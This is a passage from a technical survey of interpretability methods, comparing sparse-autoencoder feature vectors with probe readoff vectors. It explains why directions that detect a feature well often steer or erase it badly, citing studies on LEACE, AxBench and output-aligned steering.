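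A latent in an iterative SAE has a feature vector but no fixed readoff vector, because its value depends on what the earlier steps removed. If such latents are features of the network, they satisfy the linear-combination sense but not the linear-readoff sense. Costa and colleagues argue that MP-SAE finds features of this kind. In CLIP, for example, it found many latents that respond to both images and captions, whereas the latents of standard SAEs mostly respond to one or the other. But a feature that a standard SAE misses may still have a good readoff vector, as "begins with L" does. Showing that a feature has no good readoff vector would require labeling examples, fitting a probe, and finding that the probe fails.

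### New combinations of familiar features

A good decomposition should keep working when known features appear in a new combination. Suppose every training input contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3 together. Then the absence of feature 3 predicts feature 1 perfectly. A detector for feature 1 can do well on the training inputs by giving feature 3 a large negative weight, but it will fail on inputs that contain both features 1 and 3.

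Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran larger simulations of this sort, with 50 to 10,000 features in superposition. They tested how well each method detected whether feature 1 was above 0.5 on combinations missing from the training data. When they supplied the true dictionary and searched for the best sparse code for each input separately, accuracy was about 97% at every size. This showed that the features could be recovered from the sum, so any failure had to come from the method.

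SAE codes had no consistent advantage at any size over a linear probe on the raw activations. The SAE's dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions, and no encoder can make up for that. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the one-step encoder with the iterative search, recovery hardly improved.

An older method, which alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary, learned better vectors than the SAEs when there were few features. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, it needed only about 1,000 examples for its recovered values to reach a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, while the SAEs still did poorly with more data. With up to 500 features, its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, against 83% for the linear probe. It also did poorly at larger sizes, and with 5,000 features the cosine between its vectors and the true ones was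 only about 0.25.

This result is compatible with that of O'Neill and colleagues, who blame the encoder, because the two experiments held different things fixed. The one-step encoder is the weak part when the dictionary is the true one, but a better encoder helps little when the dictionary is bad. The encoder may also be partly responsible for the bad dictionary, since the decoder learns from the encoder's outputs. In the simulations of O'Neill and colleagues, both the hidden-layer encoder and the iterative method led to dictionaries that matched the true one about 10% better than the SAE's did.

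The differences are small in real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text-classification tasks on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the older dictionary method, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. In the smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. These tests used familiar kinds of text, because there is no public natural-language benchmark that holds back combinations of concepts from training. They show that the iterative search is practical with 16,384 dictionary vectors, but whether it handles new combinations better in a language model remains untested.

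### Is the activation vector a sparse sum?

SAEs never rebuild activation vectors perfectly, but some of the error can come from the SAE itself rather than from a failure of the linear-combination sense. In the CLIP results, matching pursuit reduced the unexplained variance from 30% to 24% with the same number of active latents, so about a fifth of the TopK error came from the encoder and the dictionary that trained with it. The remaining 24% could be structure that no sparse sum captures, or features that the dictionary is too small to include.

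A small reconstruction error can also be misleading. On Qwen, the TopK SAE explained 99.89% of the variance, but replacing the original activations with its output raised the model's loss by 5%. A few very large values make up much of the variance, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing those accurately while losing smaller components that the model needs. Matching pursuit explained only 0.01 percentage points more of the variance but cut the added loss by more than half.

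Even a dictionary of random vectors can partly reconstruct random activations. With 3,072 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the size of the CLIP dictionary, the 32 that best match a random activation vector can together account for roughly a quarter of its squared length. Shi and colleagues describe a more troubling result from 2026 by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained SAEs whose vectors could barely move from their random starting directions. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score without a comparison to such a baseline is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own feature vectors.

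The part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain is called "dark matter". Costa and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues that attributes some of it to features that no linear encoder can recover. Costa and colleagues suggest that in these cases the activation vector may still be a sum of feature vectors, even though linear readoff fails. They describe MP-SAE's better reconstruction as indirect evidence for this. That description seems right, because a better dictionary could also have produced the improvement.

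Engels and colleagues also reported features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week. To see how this affects the two senses, suppose the seven days have unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle. If each day is a separate 0/1 feature, the activation vector is a sum with one active term. The dot product with a day's vector is 1 for that day and 0.62 for its neighbours, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies the day. But any dot product plus a constant differs from the feature's 0/1 value by at least 0.40 on some day, so the days are readable only in the weak sense, not to within a small ε.

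We could instead treat the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as two numerical features. Then both senses hold exactly, but the features are no longer sparse, and neither means much alone. Whether the circle is a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis therefore depends on what we count as a feature.

Vompa defends the hypothesis by arguing that a linear boundary can separate each day's point from the others, even if the days don't all lie along a line. This works as long as only one day is active. If Monday and Wednesday were both active, Tuesday would get the highest reading, as happened with the 100 vectors on a circle.

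Interference can help when features often occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do. Vompa takes this observation from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that each feature is present in half of the texts and that we read feature 1 along its own vector, with the best scale and constant. The reading explains 61% of the variance of feature 1 if the features are independent, 80% if their correlation is 0.5, and 96% if it is 0.9.

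The sum still holds in all three cases, although the feature vectors are only 37 degrees apart. The readoff along φ_1 also still works on ordinary text, and it improves as the features become more correlated. It does not improve on the rare texts with only one of the two features, where feature 2, when present, still adds 0.8 to the reading before scaling. These texts are too rare for the failure to show up in average accuracy, but it is the failure that matters for new combinations of features.

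### Connections between features in two layers

SAEs on two layers of the same model can show how an earlier feature influences a later one. Whatever the earlier layer added to the residual stream is still present when the later layer reads. If the earlier activation vector is a sum of terms f_jφ_j, its direct contribution to the reading of later feature i is the sum of f_j (r′_i · φ_j), where r′_i is the later readoff vector. The strength of the direct connection from j to i is therefore

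w_ij = r′_i · φ_j.

If a weight matrix W lies between the two layers, the strength is r′_i · Wφ_j. For SAEs, r′_i is a row of the later encoder and φ_j is a column of the earlier decoder.

Other dot products give the wrong connection strength. Suppose the two features of the two-dimensional example pass unchanged from one layer to the next. Feature 2 then has no effect on the reading of feature 1, and r_1 · φ_2 is correctly 0. But the dot product of the two feature vectors is 0.8, which looks like a strong positive connection, and that of the two readoff vectors is −2.2, which looks like an even stronger negative one.

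In superposition, even the correct product is rarely zero. For example, a network might have a million features in 4,096 dimensions, again passing unchanged from one layer to the next, with random unit vectors that serve as their own readoffs. Each feature then has a genuine connection of strength 1 to itself. The other trillion or so pairs have connections with a typical strength of 0.016, but by chance about seven million of these are stronger than 0.07, whether positive or negative. The genuine connections would be clear in a table of the strongest ones, but nobody could pick out a useful connection of strength 0.07 by its size.

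Researchers at Anthropic discussed such connections in 2025 under the name *interference weights*. These connections have real effects. If "French" has a connection of 0.07 to "baseball", a French text raises the baseball reading by 0.07. The connection serves no purpose, but it does little harm because only a few features are active at once. With 20 active, the total interference in a reading is typically about 0.07, which a threshold or a negative constant easily removes. Activations on real text can therefore help show which connections matter. A connection that never changes whether the later latent is active has little effect, however many similar entries the table contains.

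SAEs can also introduce large false connections. Suppose that the earlier SAE has separate latents for "begins with L" and for what "lion" adds, with decoder columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the later SAE has absorbed "begins with L" into its "lion" latent. The later latent for "begins with L" has the encoder row (1, −1), so its connection from the earlier "lion" latent is −1. The model therefore appears to suppress "begins with L" whenever the word is "lion", but it does not. If the earlier SAE had also absorbed the feature, its "lion" column would be (0.71, 0.71) and the connection would be 0. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seeds could therefore yield different connections between the same two layers.

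## Which vector to add or remove when intervening

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs. *Steering* adds a vector to strengthen a feature, and *erasure* removes a feature. Garg and colleagues connect steering with the linear-combination sense, since one term of a sum can be changed without changing the others. But many researchers steer with a vector taken from a probe, which estimates the readoff vector rather than the feature vector.

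### Adding a vector

If we add a vector v with strength α, the reading of feature i becomes

r_i · (a(x) + αv) = r_i · a(x) + α(r_i · v).

Adding α times the feature vector φ_j raises reading j by about α and changes every other reading i by α(r_i · φ_j), which is close to zero because RΦ is close to the identity. Adding α times the readoff vector r_j instead changes the other readings by α(r_i · r_j), which need not be small.

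In the two-dimensional example, the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the readoff vectors are (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3). Adding φ_1 raises the first reading by 1 and doesn't change the second. Adding r_1 raises the first by 2.78 and lowers the second by 2.22. We could add 0.36r_1 instead, so that the first reading rises by exactly 1, but the second would still fall by 0.8 because 0.36r_1 equals φ_1 − 0.8φ_2.

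The damage is worse in the earlier construction with feature vectors c_i + 3a* and readoff vectors c_i + 3b*. Adding one of these readoff vectors raises its own feature's reading by 10 and every other feature's reading by about 9. The vector c_i is an equally good probe, but adding it raises its own feature's reading by 1 and hardly changes the others.

The one advantage of pushing along the readoff vector r_i is that it takes the shortest push to raise reading i by a given amount. In the example, a push of length 0.6 along r_1 raises the first reading as much as a push of length 1 along φ_1. Anyone who compared pushes of equal length by the probe's own reading would therefore choose the readoff vector and miss the damage to feature 2.

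Adding a feature vector also causes interference if the strength is high enough. With a million random feature vectors in 4,096 dimensions, each used as its own readoff vector, adding one of them with strength 10 raises the readoffs of about 700 absent features above a threshold of 1/2. Adding it with strength 30 raises about 140,000 above the threshold.

### Removing a feature

To remove feature i, we can measure it with r_i and subtract that amount of φ_i:

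a − (r_i · a)φ_i = (I − φ_i r_iᵀ)a.

If r_i · φ_i = 1, the new reading of feature i is exactly 0. The reading of any other feature j changes by −(r_j · φ_i)(r_i · a), which is close to zero. This operation is an *oblique projection*. It measures the feature with r_i and subtracts along φ_i, while an orthogonal projection uses the same vector for both.

The table shows what happens when we try to remove feature 1 from the two-dimensional example. Each cell gives the readings of features 1 and 2.

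| Active features | No edit | Oblique projection | Orthogonal, along φ_1 | Orthogonal, along r_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.8 |
| feature 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.8, 1 | 0, 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.8, 1 | 0, 1.8 |

The orthogonal projection along φ_1 subtracts too much when feature 2 is present, because φ_1 · a includes 0.8 from feature 2. The orthogonal projection along r_1 measures feature 1 correctly but subtracts in the wrong direction, which raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.8 whenever feature 1 was present. This also leaves a trace of feature 1 in the layer that a new probe could partly detect.

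### LEACE

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues introduce least-squares concept erasure, a method for erasing a feature using only labelled activation vectors. It requires that, after the edit, no linear predictor of the feature has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error or the logistic loss. They prove that an edit meets this requirement exactly when it makes the average activation vector the same for texts with and without the feature. A matrix P must therefore send the difference between the two averages to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activation vectors least, in mean squared distance.

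For a single 0/1 feature, the general formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference of means, and let r be the least-squares probe, rescaled so that r · δ = 1. If ā is the average activation vector, LEACE turns a into

a − (r · (a − ā))δ.

This edit is the same oblique projection, with δ as the estimate of the feature vector, except that it sets every reading to the average instead of 0. If feature i is uncorrelated with the others, δ equals φ_i and the edit removes only feature i.

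Earlier erasure methods, such as INLP, used orthogonal projections. INLP repeatedly fits a linear classifier and projects out its weights, which are a readoff vector. Each round can leave traces of the feature, as in the last column of the table. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

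They also erased part of speech from the input to every layer of seven larger models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations within the activations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than SAL in every model. But in three of the four Pythia models, the loss with LEACE was higher than that of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Missing information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the edits probably also caused errors in later layers.

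If features 1 and 2 are correlated, the difference of means for feature 1 includes part of φ_2, so LEACE also subtracts some of feature 2. It has to, because feature 2 on its own helps to predict feature 1. This is a problem if a later task needs feature 2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor called SPLINCE, which also requires the covariance between the activations and the task's labels to stay the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both LEACE and SPLINCE from one framework based on covariances.

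*MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering vector is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Then the difference of means and the least-squares probe point the same way, so there is only one vector to choose. *MidSteer* also extends the method to switching a concept, by reversing the concept's covariance with the activations instead of setting it to zero. For one 0/1 feature, this means subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts.

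The guarantee covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the group averages are equal. Suppose a reading is always 0 without the feature, but with it is −1 in three quarters of texts and 3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing. But selecting texts with readings below −0.5 would find three quarters of those with the feature and none without it.

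### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma-2, at two layers each. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, every steering method used the strength that had worked best on a separate set of instructions.

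| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but its steering score is less than half as high. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect the concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

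ReFT-r1 is a single vector trained both to detect a feature and to steer with it. It detects about as well as the probe and steers far better. So one vector can be good for both, as we'd expect when feature vectors are almost orthogonal, but training a vector only to detect doesn't seem to find such a vector.

A probe might steer badly because it is the wrong kind of vector, because the intervention moves the activations outside their usual range, or because later layers make little use of the feature. *AxBench* can't separate these explanations, but other experiments vary one of these factors at a time.

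### The same feature with different vectors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of vectors for the same feature:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Here μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference of means, and Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each of the two groups of texts. A larger λ, like the penalty on long probes, moves the direction away from the least-squares probe towards the difference of means. The feature and the layer stay the same throughout.

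They also accounted for the larger effects of stronger pushes by measuring each direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

At the main layer, the best probe was not the best steering direction for either concept in any of the models. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means. Across ten layers, the predicted order held in 59 of 60 cases, although a case also counted as holding if the best regions for probing and steering coincided. These results are the clearest evidence that the kind of vector matters.

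For sentiment, however, a direction between the two ends steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The control is also limited, because two pushes that disturb neutral text equally may disturb the task by different amounts.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved both kinds of vector from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. They multiplied each steering vector by the map from the first model to the second, and each probe by the transpose of the map from the second model to the first, to preserve the probe's readings. This is the change-of-basis rule for feature vectors and readoff vectors, applied to two networks. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in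 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance.

### Pushing activations outside their usual range

If the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors, adding φ_j to the activation vector of a text without feature j gives exactly the activation vector of a text with it. So a push of natural size need not produce an unusual activation vector. But researchers often push much harder. In one Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used pushes of length 1,000, while the activation vectors at the generated tokens had an average length of about 840. Wu and colleagues found that stronger pushes made models follow instructions less well, whichever method they used to find the vector.

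We can measure how unusual a push v is by vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which compares its size in each direction with how much the activations normally vary there. Suppose we want to raise a least-squares probe's reading by 1. The shortest push that does this is along the readoff vector r. The least unusual push, which minimises vᵀΣ⁻¹v, is proportional to Σr, which the earlier section on probes showed to be the direction of the difference of means. A probe can give large weights to directions in which activations barely vary. This does no harm when we only read with the probe, but adding the readoff vector moves the activations a long way in those directions.

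Comparing a vector with random ones partially checks whether its effect comes from the feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares SAE decoder columns with 50 random directions at the same strength. If the random directions have the same effect, that effect has little to do with the feature. But this comparison doesn't settle why a probe fails to steer, because a random vector may be more or less unusual than the probe. Sadeghi and Becker's test is better because it holds the side effect fixed, which removes much of the advantage a less disruptive vector would have. The difference of means still steered better than the best probe in that test.

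### Features that later layers hardly use

Adding αv to a layer's activations changes the output only if later layers respond to v. For small α, a given output changes by roughly α(g · v), where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the layer's activations. In effect, g is the model's own readoff vector. A probe can read a feature perfectly even when g · φ_i is zero, in which case adding a small multiple of φ_i has almost no effect on that output.

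Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this by comparing different features while using the same kind of vector for each. They gave each SAE latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its decoder column promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also among these tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of these tokens after a neutral prompt.

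Few latents in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. A latent for "primary" at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero, and a strong push along its decoder column made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and pushing along its decoder column made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

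When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average *AxBench* score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are increases of about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over their own unfiltered results. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare the filtered scores with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Filtering also drops the concepts that belong to the rejected latents, so the new averages aren't directly comparable with those of methods tested on all 500 concepts.

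Incorrect descriptions explain some of the poor SAE results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these latents came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a common finetuning method, but stayed below prompting. Filtering by output score helped only a little. The tags may also have been easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour gives worse steering than other choices, across several methods and tasks.

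Erasure experiments give similar evidence about which layer to edit. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the model's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11, even though probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Those earlier layers may contain the information before the model uses it, but later layers may also be able to rebuild what an early edit removes.

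*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept in a given layer lines up with the model's output matrix. Over 24 pairs of opposing concepts, the correlation between this measure and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. The paper calls the measure "linear accessibility", but Garg and colleagues use that term for what any readoff vector can read, not just what the model's output can read.

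What a probe can detect in a model may differ from what the model uses, so even adding the difference of means can push its behaviour in the wrong direction. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real places and invented ones, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the difference of means for "invented" made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused.

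The vectors that worked were built from rows of the output matrix. Galeone and colleagues took the average row for words that typically begin a cautious answer and subtracted the average row for words that begin a confident one. Adding the resulting vector reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions. The rows are readoff vectors, but they are the ones the model uses to choose its next word. They therefore play the role of g, the direction in which adding a vector of a given length produces the largest change.

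The same approach worked even better for formatting. Gemma always put code fences around JSON unless told not to. Subtracting the row for a code fence from the row for an opening brace gave a vector that detected the fences and, when added, removed them from every response. None of 100 random vectors of equal length did so. Yet the difference of means for the same behaviour was almost orthogonal to the vector that worked. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between a detector and a steering vector does not predict whether steering will work.

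A difference of means can sometimes make a model admit ignorance, despite the failure with invented places. Sadeghi and Becker built one from trivia questions, labelled by whether any of six answers from the model was correct, and allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Pushing towards "unknown" increased such answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept repeating the same wrong answer. The choice of texts may explain why the outcomes differed. Galeone and colleagues suspect that their difference of means captured how the prompts were built, while Sadeghi and Becker's labels came from the model's successes and failures.
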